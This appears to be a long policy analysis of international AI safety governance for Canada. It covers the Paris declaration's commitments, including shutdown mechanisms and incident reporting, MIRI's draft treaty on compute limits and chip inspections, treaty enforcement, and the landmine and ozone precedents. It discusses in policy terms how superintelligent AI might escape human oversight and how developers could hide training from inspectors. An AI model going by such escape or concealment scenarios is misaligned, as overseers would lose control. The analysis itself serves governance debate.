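Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council met to discuss the dangers of AI. Besides member states' representatives, it heard from the heads of AI companies and one speaker from outside the industry, Yoshua Bengio.

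A former OECD chief of staff criticized the meeting in IPS Journal. No women or civil society representatives spoke. The Council's mandate covers peace and security, so the discussion left out jobs, inequality and the concentration of wealth. Many members also said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The article concludes that the meeting did not settle who is in charge when something goes wrong.

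Unlike most bodies discussing AI, the Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The meeting still led company heads to ask publicly for global standards, a position other governments can hold them to.

Canada has no seat on the Council. In Ottawa that day, reporters asked Evan Solomon whether Canada was taking a leading role. He pointed to the proposed rules for chatbots and to $150 million for Bengio's research, according to Karadeglija.

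### Who signed the Paris declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting followed up on the G7 lunch at Evian and ended with a declaration called the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

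The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, and four civil-society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. According to the page, the list is still being updated. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

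The wording also differs slightly. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version omits the word, perhaps because it is an earlier draft.

The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted. No Chinese company is on the list, nor is Elon Musk's xAI. Germany, Australia and Singapore, which all supported the September Call, are missing from both lists of governments. The declaration remains open, so some of them may still join.

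### The three commitments and what they would require of Canada

The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It covers misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test methods, risk assessments and results.

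This is the easiest of the three for Canada. CAISI could publish its own results in the agreed format and contribute to the shared tests, though it would need enough staff and secure computers. The weak point is the word "non-sensitive". Publishing a recipe for a pathogen would be reckless, but a company could use the exemption to hide an embarrassing result, and the signatories did not agree on who decides what is sensitive.

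The second commitment, on responsibility, has signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, from training to use, with independent evaluation. Parliament would have to give CAISI or a new body the power to set or recognize standards, perhaps starting with the EU's to save time.

Governments also accepted that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If an American company's AI agents shut down a Canadian hospital, for example, the hospital would need to know whom it could sue and where.

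Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place ways to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". For anyone worried about superintelligence, that is the most valuable phrase in the declaration, because Canada's chatbot bill would not cover a model that is never released. However, the companies did not agree on when they would use the shutdown mechanism, or promise to let outsiders check that it works.

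Their promise on testing is looser. They agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If Politico's report is right, American authorities test first under one existing arrangement. Anthropic could therefore withhold its next Mythos model from AISI and still claim to be honouring what it signed.

The third commitment is to share information and warnings. The signatories want to classify incidents the same way and promptly report serious cyber and AI control incidents, along with earlier signs of danger. They will explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. To take part fully, Canada would need an incident-reporting duty, which it now lacks, and an office that can assess a warning and pass it on within hours.

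Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, with protection from retaliation. Canada could offer both to employees at Cohere and in foreign companies' Canadian offices. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel too, but Canadian law could not stop an employer there from firing the engineer for doing so.

### Whether non-binding promises are worth having

The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Critics mean this when they say the declaration has no "teeth". Florian Martin-Bariteau, who had brought up the Tumbler Ridge shooting, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content and that "this is what we need". He objected to the lack of regulators, and said Carney does not seem to like them.

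The Mythos episode supports his view. Voluntary testing worked in Britain as long as developers were willing and the US government did not object. It broke down over a model with advanced biology and cybersecurity skills, the kind other governments most need to understand.

The best evidence that voluntary pledges can lead to binding rules comes from the 2024 Seoul summit, where leading developers promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. California made such publication compulsory for large developers in 2025. The pledge was not the only cause of that law, but legislators can more easily require something that companies have already agreed to do.

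A declaration also suits governments that can't yet agree on rules. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan might have refused a treaty that fixed a single approach. Companies can also sign a declaration, whereas a treaty would bind only states. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris declaration even though the US government did not.

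Canada could give the declaration some force at home without waiting for the other signatories, by setting a date for opening its whistleblower channel and introducing a bill requiring incident reports. The signatories could also review one another's progress. The OECD does this for its convention against bribery, where a technical body assesses each country and members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so no country can block it alone. Under the same rule, a government that signed the declaration and did nothing could not veto its own assessment.

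### Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

The next chance to involve Washington and Beijing together is the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the agenda. He has warned that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human guidance, and that they must not do so without oversight. He wants people to be able to detect faults and intervene, developers to be open about the risks they find, and independent experts to test the most advanced models, according to El Balad.

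Burnham has asked AISI to develop international standards with the industry and to offer its expertise to other countries. He has also set up a ministerial committee on AI, which he chairs. Carney welcomed the plan on Facebook and said Canada was ready to work with Britain and its G20 partners.

Britain is also trying to mediate between the United States and China, a role that AIGS Canada had wanted for Canada. King Charles hosted executives from Nvidia, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with the chair of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance, and asked them to look for a common position. Britain is better placed than Canada to mediate because it has the presidency, an experienced testing institute and a king who can bring both sides to a meeting. Ottawa would probably achieve more by helping with the drafting than by starting a rival effort.

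The United States can block any G20 agreement, so the early goals would have to be narrow. Members might agree on what counts as a serious incident, or on a standard form for reporting test results. It would be harder but more valuable to get the US institute to share its findings with its foreign counterparts before each release, or to give them time to run their own tests. Otherwise, AISI will be writing international standards for models it may not be allowed to see.

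## A treaty to restrict the development of superintelligence

A treaty could require developers to stop building more capable models, because each government that joined would have to ban the work in its own country and let other countries check that the work had stopped. Neither shared testing nor the Paris declaration requires developers to stop.

### ControlAI's statement and its supporters

In June 2026, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a short *Campaign Statement* for Canadian parliamentarians. It describes superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. ControlAI wants Canada to treat protection from such systems, wherever they are built, as a national security priority, and to "negotiate an international 'trust but verify' regime to prohibit the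 development of superintelligent AI".

By 27 November, more than 40 parliamentarians had publicly supported the statement, according to Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026). Ishual is the pen name of Samuel Buteau, who runs the Canadian campaign almost alone and has briefed more than 135 MPs and senators since July 2025. He used to work on AI safety at Mila with Yoshua Bengio, according to ControlAI.

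The supporters make up roughly a tenth of Parliament and come from several parties. An early list included three former Liberal ministers (Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault), four Conservative MPs and four senators. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of every Bloc Québécois MP, so one party's decision accounts for perhaps half the supporters.

Signing the statement commits a politician to little, because it sets no deadline and doesn't specify what Canada should offer or give up in the negotiations. The government has gone only as far as September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which mentions verification but not a prohibition.

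Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee that an agreement should also restrict and monitor the precursors of superintelligence, such as recursive self-improvement, and that Canada should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its soil. Canada would give up little by adopting a domestic ban, and the ban would stop nobody, because nobody in Canada is close to building superintelligence. But Canadian negotiators could then ask other countries to adopt a rule that Canada already had.

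ControlAI drafted such a law for Britain, and Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who also wants compulsory testing, introduced it as a private member's bill in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

### What "trust but verify" would demand

Inspectors could check compliance with nuclear arms treaties by counting missiles, but an AI model's abilities may become clear only after training, when a ban on building superintelligence has already failed. A treaty therefore has to limit things that inspectors can measure beforehand, mainly the number of computing operations used to train a model and the chips that perform them.

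The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The paper presents the treaty's numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

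### MIRI's draft, led by the United States and China

The United States and China would form an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran inspections. Scher and colleagues give these two countries control because no agreement could work without them. The draft then sorts training runs by size:

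- Anyone could carry out a run below 10²² operations without permission.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Governments would ban every run above 10²⁴ operations, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ operations. The upper limit for training a new model, 10²⁴ operations, is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Cohere would almost certainly have to drop its plan to train "frontier-level" models.

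To enforce these limits, the treaty would give governments 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared buildings that inspectors could visit. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold by working out what a cheater could do with 16 chips. At a realistic speed, the chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore train small models in private, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

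Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared building and approve any later move. Inside the building, they would have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Devices built into the chips may eventually let inspectors check this remotely, but good ones are probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access.

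The most intrusive part of the draft is its ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would, after four years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 81 times as many operations today. The ban is meant to prevent this. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Some of them work at Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii, so Ottawa would have to forbid research that it now pays for.

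The halt might last decades. Governments would lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and once strong controls against misuse were in place.

This treaty would protect Canada a great deal but give it very little influence. American and Chinese inspectors could inspect Canadian data centres, while Canada would have no vote on the council. That may be a good bargain for a country that cannot stop either superpower anyway, but Canada cannot bring the treaty about.

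### Whether the two superpowers would agree

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and propose starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence in the United States. The penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

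The House bill would also pause development of any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Both bills are still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto any bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. He thinks an override would be very hard at today's level of concern about AI, though many Republicans favour smaller measures such as tighter controls on chip exports.

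If Washington did change its mind, it would have ways to get China to join. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* lists technical briefings on the danger, concessions on trade or chips, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. MIRI argues that the coalition would not need every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter development in other countries. This is plausible if the coalition includes the United States, but without it most of the world's AI chips would lie outside the treaty.

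### A draft that middle powers could start alone

The researchers who described the "Vassal's Wager", a middle power's bet that a superpower ally will treat it well, have drafted a treaty for countries that don't want to make that bet. They intend it to force the superpowers into a system of inspections like MIRI's. Members would start with trade restrictions, refusing to sell AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related software to non-members and limiting the AI services they buy from them.

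If a country outside the treaty went on to cross agreed red lines in its AI research, the penalties would grow from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would set the penalty for each red line in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. All members would impose it at the same time, so that a superpower could not easily single out one member.

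The drafters hope membership will become more attractive as the coalition grows. If one superpower joined, the other would face a much stronger coalition and have good reason to join too.

This plan would hurt Canada immediately. Canadian hospitals, banks and software firms would have to give up much of the American AI they use, and Canada would be restricting trade with its largest customer.

### Who would meet the 20 per cent trigger

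To spare early signatories these costs, the treaty would take effect only when its members together accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. The natural founders are wealthy allies that already work together on AI. The table uses rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Member | GDP (US$ trillion) | Population (million) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 19.4 | 450 |
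| Japan | 4.0 | 124 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 69 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 41 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 27 |
| Norway | 0.5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **33.4** | **769** |
| **Share of the world** | **30%** | **9%** |

The group easily passes the GDP test but has less than half the people it needs, a shortfall of about 860 million. India, with 1.45 billion people, could close the gap alone. Without India, the founders would need all four of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, because the three largest of those have only about 770 million people combined.

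The group needs the EU to reach 20 per cent of GDP. The EU and Britain alone would just reach that share, while the other six members would have under 13 per cent without the EU. Canada has 2 per cent of GDP and half a per cent of population, so its membership would barely affect either total.

Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips would already give the seven founders much of the power that the trade restrictions rely on. The population rule would make them wait for countries that contribute little to the chip supply chain. But it would also make the treaty more legitimate, since a ban written only by rich countries would look like an attempt to keep poorer ones from catching up. India avoids choosing sides, so the founders would probably have to offer it a lot to join, such as guaranteed access to safe AI systems.

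### The game-theory case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model in which only some conditions make racing the better choice for each superpower, whatever the other does. The paper is responding to critics, who often argue that this incentive to race means no treaty could hold.

The model has two states, one of which may be ahead. Each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that builds superintelligence safely gets a payoff of 1. Its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer damage, C, which can be larger than 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The parameter σ measures uncertainty, including doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.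 When σ is high, being ahead is less likely to decide the outcome.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and one expects the other to pause. According to the model, it should pause too if

C ≥ (W ÷ 2r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1

where r is the risk from racing. With W = 1, r = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, the answer is about 1.6. Pausing is then the better choice if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the state expects its rival to race, the catastrophe has to be much worse, about 8.9 times, before pausing is the better choice. The table gives both thresholds for equal rivals under different assumptions, using the paper's formulas.

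| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, r = 15%, σ = 0.1 | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 2.2 |
| Lower risk from racing (r = 5%) | C ≥ 2.9 | C ≥ 5.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if the other will and to race if it won't. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". A treaty with inspections would help most here, because each side could see that the other had paused. Below the lower threshold, both states race with or without inspections. The model also allows for a case in which a leader pauses out of caution and a rival well behind it races to catch up.

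Most people would say human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but governments act on their own beliefs, and Trump dismisses the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. That evidence is weaker than their mathematics, since Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

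The result also depends heavily on what "pause" means. In the model, a pause removes all risk of catastrophe, but the race continues more slowly and one of the two states still wins. An open-ended ban like MIRI's would keep either state from winning, perhaps for decades, so it would be harder to persuade them to accept it than the pause in the model.

Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications in their model: the states choose only once, and there are no companies, elections or third countries. They expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

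*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on those numbers. The main reason to race is the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this belief is right, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers, losing control of the system and undermining liberal democracy at home.

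### Defection and retaliation against single members

The draft middle-power treaty would be most vulnerable before it took effect. Signatories would have no obligations until the treaty's trigger was met, but the United States could see who had signed and threaten them one at a time. A treaty meant to isolate the American AI industry would provoke a far stronger response than Canada's digital services tax did.

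The drafters accept that their first version does not deal with this properly. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave, and argue that a government convinced it might otherwise lose its sovereignty, or its people, would not leave in exchange for lower tariffs. This may be true of a few leaders, but a treaty has to last through elections, and the next government may be less convinced. Heavy exit penalties would also discourage countries from joining.

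A group could reduce the danger by negotiating in private and signing on the same day, with enough members to meet both tests at once. Canada would be wise to insist on this. It could also ask for a fund to compensate whichever member the United States hit hardest, since that member would very likely be Canada.

### Hidden training and cheaper computation

Intelligence agencies could easily find the largest data centres because they need a lot of space and electricity. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably also locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Since the legal limit is 16 H100-equivalents, a determined government could secretly exceed it. The main concern is that it could hide enough chips to train a dangerous model, which takes fewer chips each year as training becomes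 more efficient.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could completely lose the ability to restrict AI development. Estimates of how much algorithms improve each year range from three-fold to sixty-fold, so MIRI's draft assumes the slowest rate. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. Engineers are also learning to train one model across many sites, each of which might be small enough to escape inspection.

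The creation of a dangerous model would be the hardest loss to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The finished model takes up about one terabyte, so anyone can copy it onto an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor almost every small group of chips, which is much harder than watching a few hundred large buildings.

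This is a serious problem for MIRI's draft, which would let people keep running existing models because it assumes they are not yet dangerous. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do much of the work of building a more powerful successor. If recursive self-improvement is already starting, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes, a treaty signed in 2027 might have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be a much greater burden on everyone.

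Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt. He admits that no one can identify a point of no return in advance, so the same argument for urgent action could be made in any year. But most of what he recommends is inexpensive and would be useful even without a halt. Governments would record where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying their own chips.

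Canada could do much of this monitoring without a treaty. It could require owners to register any large group of AI chips in the country, and require location checks on the computing it subsidises. The government would then know what inspectors would need to see if treaty negotiations ever began.

### The self-defence clauses

Both drafts allow force as a last resort. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article XII of its draft would let states carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. The middle-power draft would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right to self-defence.

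In MIRI's version, the superpowers would enforce the treaty, most likely against a much weaker country, whereas in the other, weaker countries would threaten two nuclear-armed states. It's hard to imagine Canada, which defends North American airspace jointly with the United States, taking part in an attack on a data centre in Texas, and American leaders would not believe the threat.

The legal claim is also weak. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that training a model is an armed attack. Hidden training is difficult to detect, so the evidence that a site had crossed a red line might be uncertain. A mistaken strike could start a war, and even an accurate one might leave copies of the model elsewhere.

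Without the clause, the coalition would have only economic pressure. The drafters doubt that this would be enough once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, because it would accept huge temporary losses in return for permanent dominance. That is a reason to start early, while trade measures might still work, but it is a poor argument for a clause that would scare away the cautious countries the treaty needs.

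### The case against a prohibition

Some critics oppose a prohibition even if governments could enforce it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than US$53 billion in investment. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but neither treaty draft calls for the United States to do that.

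A stronger objection is that a ban would lose the benefits of more capable AI. Such AI might speed up the discovery of new medicines, and during a ban lasting decades some people would die of diseases it could have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with losses for industry and financial markets. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on the chance of catastrophe without it. They consider 10 per cent far too high to accept, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would expect the ban to cause more deaths than it prevented.

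Cohere's Aidan Gomez doubts that such figures mean anything. CityNews reported that he wants many groups to help write rules "grounded in the reality of the technology as it exists today". A prohibition conflicts with that approach because it restricts today's research to prevent a system that does not exist. Supporters of a prohibition usually reply that a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act.

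A ban would also give states new powers over their citizens. Officials would track researchers and decide which mathematical ideas they could pursue. In Canada, the government would have to justify those limits under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Scher and colleagues respond that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That risk may well be greater, but a government could misuse its new powers as soon as it had them, even if no one were close to building superintelligence.

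### A milder framework convention

The Global AI Risks Initiative, a programme at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo, Ontario, proposed a gentler approach in 2024. Under its Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, countries would first agree on broad goals and a way to make decisions together. They would add binding rules later, in separate agreements called protocols, which some countries could join before others.

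The convention would cover sharing the benefits of AI as well as managing its worldwide risks. This could attract India, Indonesia or Nigeria. The middle-power treaty needs their populations, but their governments have more to gain from access to AI than from a ban. A country could also join the convention without restricting trade with anyone, so Canada would risk much less by proposing it.

The disadvantage of a framework convention is that binding limits can come years later. Countries adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005. Limits on AI that took as long would be useless if superintelligence arrived within a few years. The countries most worried about AI could shorten the delay by negotiating the first protocol alongside the convention. A protocol on locating and registering AI chips would be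 a suitable first one, because it would not require anyone to stop work and any later limit on training would depend on it.

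## Lessons from the landmine treaty and the Montreal Protocol

Canada has twice helped bring about a global ban. It led the campaign of governments behind the 1997 Ottawa Treaty on landmines, and it hosted the 1987 talks that produced the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These cases are the best evidence that it could do the same for superintelligence, better than the claim that Canada is a natural "neutral broker", because they show what Canada did and who had to cooperate.

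### The Ottawa Process

In May 1996, governments reviewing a UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a landmine ban. The obvious next forum, the UN Conference on Disarmament, also worked by consensus, so a single member could stall negotiations, as the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* pointed out. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban. Canada invited them to meet in Ottawa that October to plan one outside the UN.

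At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. No draft existed yet, and only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), who took part in the final negotiations on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the invitation surprised the diplomats in the room.

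Other countries then did much of the drafting and organizing. Austria circulated a draft within weeks and revised it after meetings in Vienna and Bonn. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that made the text hard to weaken. Only governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban could vote, while others could only observe, and a two-thirds majority of those voting could settle any disagreement.

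The United States asked for several exceptions, including one for Korea, where it relied on mines to help defend the South. The delegates discussed the requests at length, refused them, and finished ahead of schedule. In December, 14 months after Axworthy's challenge, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* gives 122). It took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

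Axworthy's partners outside government were essential. Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history* says that six non-governmental organizations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and that the campaign brought survivors into the talks. The campaign could criticize governments by name. The Red Cross could not, but it had military officers on staff who could talk to defence ministries. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and her death brought heavy press coverage.

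The negotiators also saved time on verification. Some governments wanted inspections like those for chemical weapons, but the Red Cross urged them not to let verification hold up the ban. The negotiators settled for annual reports from each member and fact-finding missions in doubtful cases. Campaigners have since done much of the checking through a yearly report called the Landmine Monitor.

### What the ban did to countries that stayed out

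For two decades the United States behaved almost like a member of the landmine treaty. It had not exported antipersonnel mines since 1992 or produced them since 1997, and it had destroyed millions, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Trump Administration Abandons Landmine Ban* (2020). Between 1991 and 2020, it is known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026).

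The treaty cannot explain all of this, because the exports stopped five years before anyone signed it. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower attributes the change in US policy to an argument that campaigners and American politicians kept up for 25 years. Officials had publicly accepted that mines cause terrible harm to civilians, so critics could keep pointing out where US policy fell short. Each administration made small concessions to quiet them. By 2014 President Obama had adopted nearly all of the ban.

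The restraint didn't last. President Trump loosened the policy in 2020, and President Biden tightened it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine two years later. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let commanders use mines anywhere in the world. His memo called the change a "force multiplier", the Daily Herald reported. The norm seems to have restrained Washington while American generals had little need for mines. Getting a government to give up a technology that it thinks will decide who dominates the century is much harder.

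The landmine treaty has failed more clearly with Russia, whose invasion of Ukraine has led to the most extensive use of mines in decades, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's war also led to the first withdrawals from the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Leaving was easy because a member needs to give only six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice expires. Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

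Ukraine, which cannot leave while it is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty. The treaty does not allow suspension, and the other members rejected it, but Ukraine has continued to make and lay mines.

The treaty has still done a great deal of good. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports 162 remaining members, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict of its own. Ninety-four countries have eliminated their entire stockpiles, a total of over 55 million mines. But mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

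### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments took 11 years to agree on even a framework treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention. It provided for joint research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs, because countries could not agree on any. Canada was the first country to ratify it, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*.

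The limits came in Montreal in September 1987, when 24 countries signed the protocol. Canada's part is easy to exaggerate. Brian Mulroney, then prime minister, shared the credit with the United States, some Nordic countries and UN leaders in a 30th-anniversary speech, printed in Policy Magazine's *The Montreal Protocol at 30*. Elizabeth May, who worked on the negotiations, later led the Green Party of Canada. In the party's account, the talks stalled over which countries would gain a market advantage, and New Zealand's environment minister found the compromise.

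The protocol first required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments later tightened this into a complete phase-out and added other chemicals, until the list passed 100. Two further provisions gave countries a reason to join:

- Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers.
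- Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1991, money from a Multilateral Fund based in Montreal, to which developed members must contribute.

Elizabeth May thinks people underrate the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. The Green Party of Canada calls it "an incomplete answer" to say the treaty succeeded because only a few chemicals had to be replaced, since members can also impose trade sanctions on a country that breaks the rules.

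But the measures worked because the largest producers took part. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans and pushed for a strong treaty. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC maker, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. For many uses, these weren't ready in 1987, but chemists knew roughly what they would be, and a legal limit gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

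The main replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too, and Canada played a leading role. By then every country had ratified the protocol. Its members have eliminated 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990, and the ozone layer should recover by mid-century, according to the Government of Canada's *The Montreal Protocol*.

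### Canada's research on verification

Canada has also funded technical groundwork before a treaty existed. In the 1980s its foreign ministry, the Department of External Affairs, ran a Verification Research Program, which it described in the brochure *Verification research* (1987). One idea the program studied was PAXSAT, a satellite for checking arms-control agreements. One version would inspect other countries' satellites in orbit, and another would look for weapons on the ground. The study concluded that sensors could identify either kind of target with considerable certainty.

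Dorn recounts in *PAXSAT* how *The Globe and Mail* praised the first version but asked why anyone should work out how to verify a space weapons ban that nobody had agreed to. The usual answer is that instruments take years to develop, and negotiators who lack them will say that a ban is unenforceable. In this case the newspaper's doubt proved justified, because governments never agreed on a general ban on weapons in space and Canada never launched a PAXSAT.

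Similar research on AI would be more likely to prove useful, because even without a treaty, governments could catch smugglers with devices that report a chip's location.

### How the conditions compare with AI

| Condition | Landmines | Ozone | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody in particular | The main CFC producers, and eventually everyone | The United States and China |
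| What a partial coalition achieves | Fewer mines and victims in each member country | Lower emissions, roughly in proportion to its members' share | Little, unless it can cut off chips |
| Substitutes | Other weapons | Other chemicals, often from the same companies | Existing and specialized AI, but nothing that offers the same power |
| Ease of detection | Use is visible, stockpiles much less so | Air samples reveal large hidden emissions | Large data centres are visible, small sites and research are not |
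| Time available | Years, with lives lost to delay | Decades, with room to correct mistakes | Unknown, perhaps a few years |

The landmine treaty is a weaker analogy for AI than the Montreal Protocol, though people who want Canada to lead on AI tend to prefer it because Canada set the deadline and won against American opposition. Axworthy could go ahead without the countries that objected because the treaty could protect people in member countries without them. A farmer is safer when his own country clears its fields, even if China keeps its stockpile of mines. But a ban on superintelligence that left out the United States would leave Canadians exposed to a system built there.

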